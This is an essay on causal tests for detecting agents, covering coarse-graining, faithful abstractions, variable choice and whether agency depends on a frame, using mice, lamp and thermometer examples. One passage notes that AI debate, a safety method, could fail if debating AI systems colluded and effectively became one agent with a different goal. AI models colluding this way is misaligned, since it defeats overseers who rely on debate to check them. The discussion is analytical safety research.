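Coarse-graining can erase an agent, because a model with a single variable never contains one. A fairer question is whether a coarse model that is faithful to the detailed one can create or erase an agent. Faithful here means meeting Jørgensen and colleagues' definition of a strong mechanised abstraction, which requires that the two models give the same results under matching interventions and that every setting of a coarse mechanism has a detailed counterpart.

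### Two mice that cancel out

Suppose two mice live in separate but identical rows of three squares. In both rows, a mouse reaches its chosen side with probability p, and the cheese is on the right with probability q. One mouse seeks the cheese and the other avoids it. When p or q is one half, the choice doesn't change either mouse's chance of reaching the cheese, and in that case the seeker goes right and the avoider goes left.

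| p | q | Seeker | Avoider | Number heading right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | Right | Left | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | Left | Right | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | Left | Right | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | Right | Left | 1 |

In a frame with separate variables for each mouse, the test finds two agents. Suppose the experimenter instead records only how many mice head right, how many end up on the right, and how many get cheese. Because the rows are identical, these totals don't depend on which mouse went which way. For example, if one mouse heads each way and p is 0.75, the chance that both end up on the right is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19%, whichever mouse headed right.

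The experimenter can change the ice in both rows together, change the cheese in both rows together, or set how many mice head right. Under these interventions, the three totals form a strong mechanised abstraction of the detailed model. But exactly one mouse heads right whatever the ice and the cheese are like, so no mechanism responds to any other and the test finds no agent.

The coarse model can't represent interventions that treat the mice differently, because it has only one mechanism for the cheese in both rows. Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese in the seeker's row only, so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.1 there. The seeker turns left, the avoider keeps going left, and the number heading right falls to zero. Even the total would then show that something had adapted. But the experimenter couldn't simply add this intervention to the coarse model, because the expected number of mice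 that get cheese would depend on which mouse is where, and the model doesn't record that. With one mouse on each side, the expected number would be 0.2 if the seeker was on the right and 1.8 if the seeker was on the left.

Theorem 1 assumes that the experimenter can make a variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way, so it doesn't cover this coarse model, where only two such ways are available. When p is 1, the number ending up on the right equals the number heading right, and when p is 0, it equals two minus that number.

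Beckers and Halpern write that merging variables makes sense only if they "work the same way" under the allowed interventions. The two mice's choices have the same effects on the totals but different causes, and that difference matters only once a model includes mechanisms that respond to each other. Total cholesterol also merges two variables that pull in opposite directions, but it predicts heart disease badly, so a modeller has some warning that merging them may be a problem. The mouse totals predict each other well, so a modeller gets no such warning.

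However, coarse-graining erases the agent only when seekers and avoiders balance exactly. With two seekers, one avoider and p at 0.75, the number heading right is two when the cheese is mostly on the right and one when it is mostly on the left. If p is one half, the number is two wherever the cheese is. Because the response to the cheese disappears when the choices have no effect, the test finds one agent.

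The way the mice break ties matters too. If both of the original mice went right when they had no reason to prefer either side, the number heading right would be two whenever p or q was one half, and one otherwise. Moving q from 0.9 to 0.5 would then change the number from one to two, unless p was already one half. The test would again find an agent, but only if the experimenter tried exactly one half. Theorem 1 requires each agent to break ties consistently, but the direction doesn't matter there.

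### When the parts never adapt

It would be more surprising if coarse-graining could create an agent from parts that never adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues use two definitions to prove a result meant to rule this out in some cases.

Under the first definition, a mechanism is an agent, relative to a utility and a notion of rationality, if its rule is always one that a rational agent with that utility could use. The main notion of rationality is best response, which allows only the rules with the highest expected utility. Everything is an agent in this sense relative to a constant utility, but the resulting predictions are true but uninformative.

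A non-trivial agent must also behave differently under two settings of the other mechanisms, even when its parents have the same values. That is, P(S | parents of S) must differ between the two settings.

Proposition 16 concerns a variable S in a coarse model that is a strong mechanised abstraction of a detailed one. It states that S is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

- The coarse model keeps the values of S's parents apart, so that no two detailed values become the same coarse value.
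- The mechanisms of the detailed variables behind S never respond to any other mechanism.

The proof compares any two settings of the other coarse mechanisms:

1. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting has a detailed counterpart.
2. The detailed mechanisms behind S don't respond to the change from one setting to the other, so S's detailed variables depend on the detailed parents in the same way under both.
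3. Someone who knows the parents' coarse values also knows their detailed values, so S depends on its coarse parents in the same way under both settings too.
4. The coarse model gives the same results as the detailed one, so S behaves the same under both settings in the coarse model.

Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like this could help with AI debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. The method could fail if the debaters colluded and effectively became one agent with a different goal. But Proposition 16 can't rule out collusion between debaters that are still learning, because their decision rules respond to other mechanisms, so the proposition's second condition fails.

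### A lamp that seems to adapt

A lamp with two switches, A and B, shows why the first condition matters. Each switch is on or off at random, independently of the other. The lamp is connected to both switches, but with its present wiring it is lit exactly when A is on, whatever the position of B. An observer records whether the lamp is lit and how many switches are on, but not which ones.

When neither switch is on, the lamp is off, and when both are on, it is lit. When exactly one is on, the lamp is lit only if that switch is A. If A is on with probability a and B with probability b, the chance of this is:

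P(lit | one switch on) = a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

| P(A on) | P(B on) | P(lit when one switch is on) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The lamp copies switch A throughout, but to an observer who sees only how many switches are on, the lamp's rule for responding to that number seems to change whenever someone changes how often the switches are on.

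The same problem can arise with economic data. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) describes two identical shops, each selling two products, whose owners want to know how revenue depends on total sales. Suppose the products cost $10 and $2, and their sales are independent and vary equally. One owner changes total sales while keeping the mix of products usual for each total, and finds that an extra sale brings in $6 on average. The other uses advertising to change sales of only the $2 product, and finds that an extra sale brings in $2.

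Zhu and colleagues prove that an intervention gives the same results as observation if it keeps the usual mix behind each total. They point out that the relationship then depends on context, because the usual mix can change. If the variance of the $10 product's sales tripled, an extra sale would bring in (3 × $10 + $2) / 4 = $8 on average instead of $6, even with both prices unchanged.

Adding variables together can also make unlinked variables appear linked. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) shows that two sums can be dependent given a third sum, even when the underlying variables are independent given the third variable. In linear systems, the sums keep this conditional independence. The lamp's problem remains in linear systems, though, because the shops' revenue is a linear function of sales.

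The observer's model of the lamp is a strong mechanised abstraction. The mechanism for the number of switches on has to include both probabilities, a and b, because swapping 0.9 and 0.5 between the switches leaves the distribution of that number unchanged but changes the chance that the lamp is lit when one switch is on from 0.9 to 0.1. The lamp's coarse mechanism consists of the three probabilities that it is lit when zero, one or two switches are on.

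The allowed interventions on the lamp all rewire it to respond only to the total. Every coarse setting then has a detailed counterpart, and the two models agree under every allowed intervention. The lamp's actual rule, copying A, has no coarse counterpart, but Jørgensen and colleagues allow this because their intervention mappings don't have to cover every detailed setting.

The lamp's wiring never responds to anything, so it meets the second condition of Proposition 16. It fails the first because "only A is on" and "only B is on" have become the same value, so the proposition doesn't apply. The lamp does behave differently under different settings of the switches.

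The lamp even counts as a non-trivial agent, because every rule is a best response under a constant utility and the definition otherwise requires only that the lamp's behaviour change. Banning constant utilities wouldn't solve this. Suppose the utility is 1 if no switch is on and the lamp is off, or if both switches are on and the lamp is lit, and 0 otherwise. The lamp always maximises this utility. When one switch is on, the utility is 0 whatever the lamp does, so the apparent change in its rule doesn't affect the utility.

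A stricter definition could require that the old rule do worse than the new one under the new setting. The mouse on the ice would pass, because if it kept heading right after the cheese moved to the left, its chance of getting the cheese would be 30% instead of 70%. The lamp would fail for any utility that depends only on the lamp and the number of switches on, because the lamp can't affect the switches and the best response to a given total is the same however often that total occurs.

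Kenton and colleagues' test also gives the right answer here. The lamp has no effects in this frame, so it can't count as a decision. Adding an effect, such as a moth that flies towards the light, wouldn't change this result, because the lamp would respond in the same way if the moth ignored the light.

### A policy that sees the cheese

The test does find a new agent in a coarse model of the earlier policy that can see the cheese and goes left by default. There is no agent in a frame whose variables are the cheese's location, the side the policy chooses and whether it gets cheese.

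The coarse frame leaves out the location, which becomes part of the mechanism that determines whether the policy gets cheese.

| Where the cheese is | Which choice gets cheese | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left only | Goes left |
| Right | Right only | Goes right |
| Both sides | Either | Goes left |
| Neither side | Neither | Goes left |

The choice responds to the cheese in the first two rows but not in the last two, where the choice doesn't affect whether the cheese is obtained. The test therefore finds an agent. This coarse model is a strong mechanised abstraction if interventions on the policy can only force it to one side. It also satisfies all five assumptions of Theorem 1, because the four placements cover every deterministic way that getting cheese could depend on the choice.

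The example also shows that Proposition 16 needs another condition. Both of its existing conditions hold, because the choice has no parents in the coarse model, so no parent values have merged, and the policy's rule never responds to another mechanism. But the choice is still a non-trivial agent, with getting cheese as its utility. The second step of the proof wrongly assumes that S's behaviour given its coarse parents depends only on S's own mechanism. Here it also depends on the cheese's location, which is no longer among the parents.

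The thermometer without its blueprint has the same gap, because the designer adapts but the builders' rule never changes. The proof works if S is a single variable in the detailed model and its parents in the coarse model represent exactly its parents in the detailed one.

### How far the expectation holds

A different requirement, that the intervention mappings cover the rule each component actually follows, would rule out all three cases. If a component's rule never changes, fixing the component at that rule makes no difference in the detailed model, whatever the settings of the other mechanisms. The two models give matching results, so fixing the coarse mechanism at the translated rule makes no difference in the coarse model either. The coarse component therefore follows the same rule under every setting and can't be a non-trivial agent or a decision in Kenton and colleagues' test.

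The lamp would fail this requirement because "copy A" would need a single chance of being lit when one switch is on, and the table lists three. The policy would fail because "go to the cheese" would have to mean always going left or always going right. The actor-critic would still pass because its mappings cover every action the actor could choose. But the requirement would also exclude the model of the thermometer without its blueprint, which Kenton and colleagues consider reasonable.

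Many everyday coarse variables may not allow a faithful model at all. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example with two averages, the first of X₁ and X₂ and the second of Y₁ and Y₂, where X₁ affects Y₁ and Y₂ affects X₂. Raising the first average through X₁ changes the second, but raising it through X₂ does not. Raising the second average through Y₂ changes the first. Which average seems to be the cause therefore depends on which actions are available. An experimenter who tests for agents with variables like these has no guarantee against missing a real agent or finding a false one.

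When a faithful model meets the extra requirement, finding an agent is good evidence that the component behind the decision adapts. The component may still not be an agent at the detailed level, since some things adapt without being agents, like the predicted clicks in the recommendation system. Finding no agent is much weaker evidence that there are none, because the three totals for the two mice meet the same requirement and a test on them finds neither agent. Kenton's expectation is therefore least reliable when the coarse test finds nothing and the experimenter decides not to look further, which is when screening would depend on it most.

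## Rules for choosing variables and what they leave open

Some of the misleading frames described so far, such as the one that counts switches without recording which are on, look like poor choices of variables. Good modelling practice might rule them out. Kenton and colleagues give some advice on choosing variables, and recommend ones that:

- matter to the modeller, either because an agent could use them to influence things or because they are valuable in themselves
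- the modeller clearly knows how to measure and set, along with their mechanisms
- have values that cover every possibility and exclude each other
- are logically independent, so that no value of one variable rules out a value of another

The first recommendation already refers to an agent, so a modeller needs some idea of what an agent might do and want before running a test to find one. A wrong guess does little harm if the model still includes the right variable, but the test can't reveal that a variable is missing.

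### Combinations that can't occur

The rule that variables should be logically independent comes from *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011). Suppose one variable records whether Martha says "hello" and another records whether she says it loudly. Nobody can make Martha say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", so that combination of values is meaningless. The rule matters for the agent test because Algorithm 1 has to try every combination.

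The rule also excludes a frame that includes both the individual choices of two mice and the number of mice heading right, because that number can't be one if both mice head right. A modeller must keep either the choices or the number, and the rule doesn't determine which.

Other mistakes produce equations that contradict each other. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a careless camper goes camping in early June unless there is a forest fire in May. If he goes, he leaves a campfire burning and starts a forest fire. With a single yes-or-no variable for a forest fire, he camps exactly when there is no fire, and there is a fire exactly when he camps, so the equations have no solution. Using separate variables for fires in May and June solves the problem.

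The right level of detail for one variable can depend on what else the model includes. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a stuck door that opens only if the homeowner gives it a solid push. Two values, "solid push" and "no solid push", are enough to predict whether it opens. But if any push sets off an alarm, a model that includes the alarm needs three values: no push, a normal push and a solid push.

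Halpern and Hitchcock think such considerations help people defend or criticise a model, but usually don't rule out all but one. They write that "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables." But once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) warns that the choice of variables is a powerful modelling tool that people can abuse.

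### Interventions with no definite effect

Total cholesterol seems to follow all four recommendations. Doctors care about it, can measure it and can change it with a diet. But Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines argued in 2004 that an intervention on it is ambiguous. Setting the total to 200 has no definite effect on heart disease, because it leaves the mix of LDL and HDL open. The table counts one risk point for each unit of LDL and takes one away for each unit of HDL, as before:

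| LDL | HDL | Total | Risk points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 70 | 200 | 60 |
| 150 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| 130 | 50 | 180 | 80 |
| 150 | 70 | 220 | 80 |

A larger or more careful trial would not remove the ambiguity. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* points out that it remains even without random error or hidden common causes, because the variable itself is unsuitable. The usual remedy is to replace total cholesterol with separate variables for LDL and HDL. *But Where Do the Variables of My Causal Model Come From* explains that seemingly conflicting trials then become consistent.

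Whether a variable is suitable depends on which effects the modeller wants to study. For example, setting total cholesterol to 200 would have a definite effect if the only other variable were the total printed on a laboratory report.

James Woodward's *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2016) defends several criteria for choosing variables in causal analysis. Variables should be well-defined targets for intervention and have unambiguous effects. It should be possible to set each variable to any of its values regardless of the values of the others, which is a causal version of logical independence. Woodward also favours variables whose causal relationships stay stable when background conditions change.

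These criteria don't settle the level of detail. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, criticises an earlier version of Woodward's theory for having too few effective constraints on variables. Depending on how people apply it, the theory either can't favour high-level explanations or favours ones that are too abstract. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* instead justifies choices by the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. Scientists often choose variables this way, but it makes the choice depend on their equipment.

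A coarse variable for an agent's action can be ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol. Suppose the mouse on the ice can also stay in the middle square, where there is no cheese, and the experimenter records only whether it moves. With the cheese mostly on the right, moving right gives a 70% chance of cheese and moving left gives 30%. Making the mouse "move" therefore has no definite effect on its chance of getting cheese.

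The ambiguity is easy to miss because the mouse always picks the better direction. When the cheese is mostly on the right, the experimenter sees that the mouse moves and gets cheese 70% of the time. When the cheese is mostly on the left, the mouse goes left instead, and the experimenter sees the same thing. The value "move" covers both directions, so the experimenter can't see that the mouse has adapted. The experimenter could still detect that the mouse adapts by putting cheese in the middle square, because the mouse would then stay where it is.

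### Grouping states by their effects

Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona developed causal feature learning, a method that avoids ambiguous interventions by building coarse variables from detailed data. They began with images, where the detailed variables are pixels. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) describes the method as searching all the coarse variables that someone could construct from an image, rather than choosing from a list of plausible features.

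The central idea is to put two detailed states in the same group if they have the same effects. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) gives the formal definition. States x₁ and x₂ belong together if, for every outcome y:

P(y | do(x₁)) = P(y | do(x₂))

Here "do" means that someone sets the state instead of observing it. In the cholesterol example, the last two rows of the table belong together because both give 80 risk points, even though their totals differ (180 and 220). The first two rows belong in different groups, even though both have a total of 200. The method would therefore replace total cholesterol with the difference between LDL and HDL.

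*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) acknowledges that the new variables may be barely coarser than the original ones, if at all. This happens when almost every detailed state has slightly different effects, which leaves few states to group together.

The agent test creates a further difficulty because it changes the mechanisms that determine those effects. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, going left and going right both give the mouse a 50% chance of cheese. Causal feature learning would merge them into one value, and an experimenter who used that variable could not see the mouse change direction. To avoid this, a group should contain only states that have the same effects under every mechanism the experimenter might try.

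*Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) adapts the method so that the level of detail depends on a decision-maker's utility. A doctor may give the same advice to patients with a 10.0% and a 10.1% risk of heart disease. Grouping strictly by effects separates these patients, but the doctor loses nothing by merging them. Strict grouping also merges two diets that have the same effect on the heart, but a patient who can afford only one of them has a reason to keep them separate.

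This brings an agent into the choice of variables, but that agent is the person using the model, not the system under test. Choosing the variables that matter to the system itself would be circular, because the test is supposed to find out what those are. Using the modeller's own utility avoids the circularity but makes the result depend on the modeller's interests. A trapper who only needs to know where the mouse ends up might leave out the cheese, and the test would then classify the mouse's position as a utility. A shopkeeper worried about the cheese would include it and get a different result.

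### Learning the variables from data

Learning variables from data alone might not remove this dependence on the modeller, because two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. Each set can be translated into the other, which suggests that neither is the correct one. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends this result, which is due to Spirtes, to linear models in general, then asks how far the available interventions or a preference for simplicity can help people choose between such sets.

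Cholesterol shows how these two considerations can conflict. Instead of LDL and HDL, a modeller could use their total and their difference. Anyone who knows one pair can calculate the other, and within normal ranges an intervention can set either member of a pair while holding the other fixed. In the second pair, the total has a definite effect of zero on heart disease, because raising it while holding the difference fixed adds equal amounts of LDL and HDL, whose effects cancel. This model is simpler, since only the difference affects the disease. But if a drug lowers LDL alone, the first pair represents the treatment more directly.

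Methods for learning coarse variables therefore need assumptions that rule out alternatives. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) assume in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* that the detailed variables affect each other only through a smaller number of hidden factors. Each factor summarises some detailed variables and affects others. For example, a factor might be a concept that a group of neurons in a network jointly represents. Saulus and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a model containing only the factors is a faithful abstraction of the detailed model.

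Identifying the factors uniquely requires further assumptions. The detailed variables must include all their common causes, and the dependences between them must match the causal graph. Each factor must depend on at least two detailed variables. It must also have "anchors", meaning at least one detailed variable that affects only this factor and at least one that only this factor affects. Without anchors, splitting a factor in two might leave the data unchanged. The theory also assumes that researchers know the number of factors.

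Under these assumptions, the graph is unique except for the order of the factors. The values of each factor are less constrained, because researchers could relabel them in any reversible way without affecting the detailed variables. If the factors are linear summaries, researchers can only rescale or shift their values. Neither kind of change is a problem for the agent test, since renaming "left" and "right" doesn't change whether a mouse adapts.

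In simulations where the theory allows recovery up to rescaling, the average correlation between the learned and true factors was 0.83, but it fell to 0.63 when the relationships were nonlinear in both directions. Saulus and colleagues also trained five small neural networks to recognise numbers divisible by 6, and looked for three factors among the 96 neurons in each network. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The match with divisibility by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on a measure that includes nonlinear relationships. The researchers can't tell whether their method missed a check for divisibility by 3 or the networks solved the problem differently.

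Other methods need different assumptions. Saulus and colleagues write that a 2024 method by Yuchen Zhu and others requires linear models and assigns each detailed variable to only one factor. Another 2024 method, by Armin Kekić and others, builds the coarse model around a target the researcher has already chosen. Even the 2026 method starts from a list of detailed variables, such as a network's neurons, and somebody still has to choose those variables.

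### Variables at several levels in one model

Another approach is to include detailed and coarse variables in the same model, which the rule about logical independence forbids. Ordinary causal graphs can't represent such a model properly. Suppose a boiler's output depends on the average temperature of several rooms, plus some random variation. Once the average is known, the individual temperatures give no further information about the output, and vice versa. A graph that showed both facts would also have to show that the output is unrelated to any of these temperatures, which is false.

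*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) replaces the graph with a list of independent sources of randomness, called factors. Every variable, whatever its level of detail, is a function of these factors. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. For variables in an ordinary causal graph, this order matches the order of causes and effects.

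This helps with the lamp that copies switch A and ignores switch B. If each switch is treated as a factor, the lamp's history contains only A, while the history of the number of switches that are on contains both A and B. The lamp therefore comes before the number, so the number can't be its cause. The coarse causal model had an arrow from the number to the lamp, which made the lamp seem to adapt.

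Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every choice of probabilities for the factors. If someone tosses two fair coins, the first result is statistically independent of whether the two results match, but only because the second coin is fair. If the second coin came up heads 51% of the time, a match would be slightly more likely when the first coin came up heads. The first result and the match share a factor, the first toss, so they are not structurally independent.

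The theory lets modellers compare levels without choosing between them, but they still have to choose the factors. Any set of data fits a model with just one factor, and may fit many others. With only one factor, every variable that can change has the same history, so none comes strictly before another. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that their theory could help people understand agents, but they develop it for independence and order in time, not for the mechanism interventions that the agent test needs.

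### The thermometer again

The thermometer's three frames are a good test of these rules: the full frame, one that omits the blueprint, and one that omits whether the reading is correct.

Each frame can help answer a reasonable question, and people can measure and change everything in it. A modeller can also make the values exhaustive and mutually exclusive, for instance by adding "other" to a list of thermometer types. Whether the variables are logically independent depends on what "correct" means. If it means "correct in Celsius", a Fahrenheit thermometer can never be correct, but if it means correct on whatever scale people use, a Fahrenheit thermometer could be correct if people switched to that scale.

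Ambiguity doesn't exclude any of the frames either. When the second modeller omits the blueprint, changing either the blueprints or how the builders read them can change which thermometers they make. Both changes have the same effect on correctness if they produce the same thermometers. The rules would exclude a coarser variable that recorded only whether the builders made a thermometer, because its effect on correctness would depend on which type they made.

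All three frames therefore remain possible, and the thermometer can still be a decision, a utility or a chance variable. Woodward's preference for stable relationships gives some reason to include the blueprint, because the builders' way of turning blueprints into thermometers stays the same when the scale changes. But the designer's rule for drawing blueprints still changes. A modeller who wanted this rule to be stable too could add the scale as an input, so that the designer always follows the rule "use the current scale". Taking the preference for stability this far would remove the changes that the test uses to identify agents, so the test would find none.

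Halpern and Hitchcock suggest another standard, which they apply to claims about what caused an event. Critics have a reason to reject any one model offered in support of a claim that keeps changing as variables are added, but if the claim stops changing, that is a strong reason to accept the model. By this standard, the claim that the thermometer is a decision does badly, because adding the blueprint turns the thermometer into a chance variable. The claim that an agent is present does better because it holds in all three frames, though it would no longer hold if the scale were added as an input to the designer's rule.

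## The argument that agency depends on a frame

If no rule selects a single frame for the thermometer, perhaps no rule selects one for agents in general. David Abel and colleagues make a similar argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* and conclude that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame.

### Four conditions for agency

Abel and colleagues adapt their definition of agency from *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009). A system has agency if it meets four conditions, and they argue that each one requires a further decision before anyone can check it:

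- The system is an individual, separate from its surroundings. Somebody has to decide where it ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- The system is the source of its own actions. Somebody has to choose the causal variables that would show this.
- The system has goals. Somebody has to decide which goals are meaningful, because even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C.
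- The system adapts its actions to its goals. Somebody has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

They call the four decisions together a reference frame, which is broader than "frame" meaning a set of variables. They also call the decisions arbitrary.

The condition about individuality gives the argument little support, because a different boundary picks out a different system. A traveller weighs 70 kg alone and 85 kg with a suitcase, but that doesn't show that weight depends on a frame. Likewise, a thermostat alone and a thermostat with its designers are different systems, so they can get different verdicts. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

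The condition about goals relies on a well-known problem in inferring goals from behaviour. If a system's reward is always zero, every policy is optimal, so behaviour can never rule that reward out. The problem is less serious for a causal test, which uses interventions as well as observation. The broken thermostat would still choose 20°C if the effects of its settings changed, so the test wouldn't count 20°C as its goal. No intervention can rule out a reward of zero, but like the constant utilities that Jørgensen and colleagues discuss, it predicts nothing, which is a good reason not to call it a goal.

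The argument has better support for the adaptivity condition. Abel and colleagues consider a policy that maps each input to an action. The policy adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the mapping counts. This is why the causal test gives opposite results for the earlier policy that can see the cheese.

### The source of an action

Abel and colleagues explain what it means to be the source of an action with the example of a wrecking ball knocking over a wall. The energy comes from the ball and its operator, so the wall is not the source of its own fall, whereas a bird is the source of its own wingbeats.

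They turn to Kenton and colleagues for a more exact account, and describe their test as identifying roughly this property. They quote the journal version of the paper, which describes discovering an agent as "relative to a frame – a choice of variables that appear in our causal model". From this they derive the stronger claim that two plausible choices of variables can lead to different conclusions about whether there is an agent.

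In the wall example, the choice of variables can change the test's result. Suppose the operator is clearing a site according to a plan. One frame contains the swing of the ball, the fall of the wall, and whether the site matches the plan. The test labels the swing a decision and the match a utility, because the operator wouldn't swing if the plan called for keeping the wall.

If the frame leaves out the swing, the wall falls when the plan is to remove it and stands when the plan is to keep it, and this response disappears if every site counts as matching. The test therefore labels the wall's fall a decision. Both frames still contain an agent. The label means only that something controls whether the wall falls, and does so for a purpose. It doesn't mean that the wall is the agent, even though the wall now looks like the source of its own fall.

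The thermometer example has the same limitation. Only the labels change between its frames, so it doesn't support the claim that plausible frames can differ on whether agency is present.

Other cases support the claim, including the two mice whose totals never change and the policy that can see the cheese. In both, the coarser frame predicts its own variables correctly, so a modeller could reasonably choose it. The claim therefore seems true, but Abel and colleagues don't give the evidence needed to support it.

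Besides the source of an action, the test also covers goals and adaptivity, because it finds a decision only if something adapts for the sake of something else. Anyone who accepts Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent could therefore base the whole argument on this one premise. For anyone who doesn't, a disagreement between two frames might be about the system's goals rather than the source of its actions.

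### Combining the conditions

Abel and colleagues reason that if agency means meeting a set of conditions, and whether a system meets each one depends on a decision, then agency depends on those decisions too. This doesn't necessarily follow. A system could be the source of its actions but have no meaningful goals in one reference frame, and have goals but not be the source of its actions in another. Both properties change, but the system lacks agency in both frames.

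The argument works if people can make the four choices separately. They could then pick the most generous option for every condition, find an agent, and no longer find one after changing a single choice. In a causal test, people can't always make the choices separately, because one list of variables determines both the decisions and the utilities.

A test that needs a frame can still give the same answer in every frame. A surveyor needs a pair of axes to calculate the distance between two trees from their coordinates, but the distance is the same whichever way the axes point. Similarly, whether an agent is present doesn't change across the thermometer's three frames.

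A proof would have to address both points. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of reference frames to later work. They suspect that existing research contains the necessary pieces.

### Relative, arbitrary and not a fact

Abel and colleagues claim that a verdict on agency is relative to a frame and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. These two claims are easy to confuse with each other and with a third, that there is no fact about what is an agent. Abel and colleagues don't deny that there are facts about agency, and they expect a science of agency to be possible once it takes frames into account.

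Velocity shows that something can be relative and still be a fact. Suppose a passenger walks forwards at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30. The passenger's speed is 1 relative to the train, 31 relative to the ground, and 51 relative to a train approaching at 20. Anyone can check these figures, and there is an exact rule for getting from one to another. If something moves at speed v in one frame, and that frame moves in the same direction at speed u relative to a second frame, the speed in the second frame is:

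(v + u) / (1 + uv/c²)

Here c is the speed of light. For trains, the bottom of the fraction is almost exactly 1, so the speeds effectively add up. If both speeds are half the speed of light, the combined speed is 0.8c.

Velocity also shows that a quantity can depend on a frame without the choice of frame being arbitrary. A physicist could measure velocities relative to a spinning merry-go-round, but in that frame a freely rolling ball follows a curve even though nothing pushes it sideways. Frames that don't spin or accelerate avoid this problem, which is a reason to prefer them. The choice among those frames is arbitrary, because the laws of physics are the same in all of them. Physicists had to discover that about the laws, because it doesn't follow from the fact that velocity is relative.

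The choice of frame for agency isn't completely arbitrary either, since good modelling practice excludes variables such as total cholesterol. Abel and colleagues seem to accept some limits, because they refer to "plausible" boundaries and variables. Their argument shows at most that the facts are compatible with more than one frame.

### Translating between frames

If agency is like velocity, there should be rules for translating a verdict from one frame into another. Such rules exist when a modeller has the full causal model. To find the verdict in a smaller frame, the modeller sums over the variables it leaves out, as with the thermometer's blueprint, and runs the test on the resulting model. This also requires knowing the background conditions, such as the cheese's usual location if the frame omits that variable. Two people who reach different verdicts can then work out why they differ.

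This method works only from a larger frame to a smaller one. In a frame with only the choice and the position, the test gives the same verdict for a mouse that wants the cheese and one that just likes the warm right-hand square. The full frame distinguishes the two mice, but nobody can work out its verdict from the smaller one. By contrast, anyone who knows the train's speed can convert velocities in either direction.

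Sometimes neither frame contains the other, as with the thermometer's two smaller frames. Comparing them requires a model with all three variables.

Jørgensen and colleagues' definition of a mechanised abstraction comes closest to a general rule, but it guarantees only that predictions match, not that verdicts do. Their Proposition 16 does concern verdicts, but they think developing a more complete theory of when agency emerges is an important task for future work.

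### Whether agency becomes a matter of perspective

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that if agency depends on a frame, it is a property of a perspective and not an objective feature of the system.

The comparison with velocity answers part of this objection. Two people who measure the passenger's speed relative to the ground will get the same result, so that speed is not a matter of opinion. Two experimenters who test a system in the same frame should also get the same result.

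There is also a reply based on Kagan and colleagues' own method, which divides systems into three classes. Some systems have no memory. Others have an internal state that records past inputs, but process information by a fixed rule. In the highest class, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system does, and only these systems can be agents. Leaving out random noise, the simplest system in the highest class follows two equations:

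- Output now = T(input now)
- Next T = G(T now, output now)

T is the changing rule and G determines how it changes. But G never changes, so a modeller could count T as part of the system's internal state. The system would then have a memory and a fixed rule, which puts it in the middle class. Suppose a device doubles its input until an output exceeds 10, and from then on copies its input. A modeller could say that its rule changed from doubling to copying, or that it followed one rule all along and remembered the large output.

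The paper's examples have the same ambiguity. One is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. Kagan and colleagues say that its rule is fixed because the equations for its internal state stay the same. They then add two slowly changing variables, which adjust its sensitivity and baseline, and say that its rule now changes, even though fixed equations govern those variables too.

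Kagan and colleagues could answer that slow changes count as changes in the rule and fast ones as changes in the state. Their measurements suggest a similar distinction. They estimated how strongly each device responded to its input over periods of about four seconds. The ordinary memristor's responsiveness settled at a constant level, while the adaptive one's changed during the experiment. They warn that longer periods could hide real changes by averaging them out. The difference between the devices is therefore real, but relative to a timescale.

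The objection is more serious when people need a single answer. Kagan and colleagues hope to help assess systems such as cultures of living neurons, where agency may be relevant to ethics, although they don't think agency alone gives a system moral status. An ethics committee would get little help from a verdict that changed with the frame. This is a reason to want a frame-free definition of agency, but it doesn't show that one exists.

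### Other responses

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, argue that accounts that describe agents from the outside, including Kenton and colleagues', may give different results depending on what level of agency the observer assumes. The lowest level is pursuing a goal, and higher levels include switching between goals and generating new ones. They also object that predicting behaviour doesn't reveal its causes, although this objection applies less to a test based on interventions.

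Their alternative is to model the internal process that starts a system's actions. This process requires a distinction between the system and its environment, which they take as given, so somebody still has to decide where the system ends.

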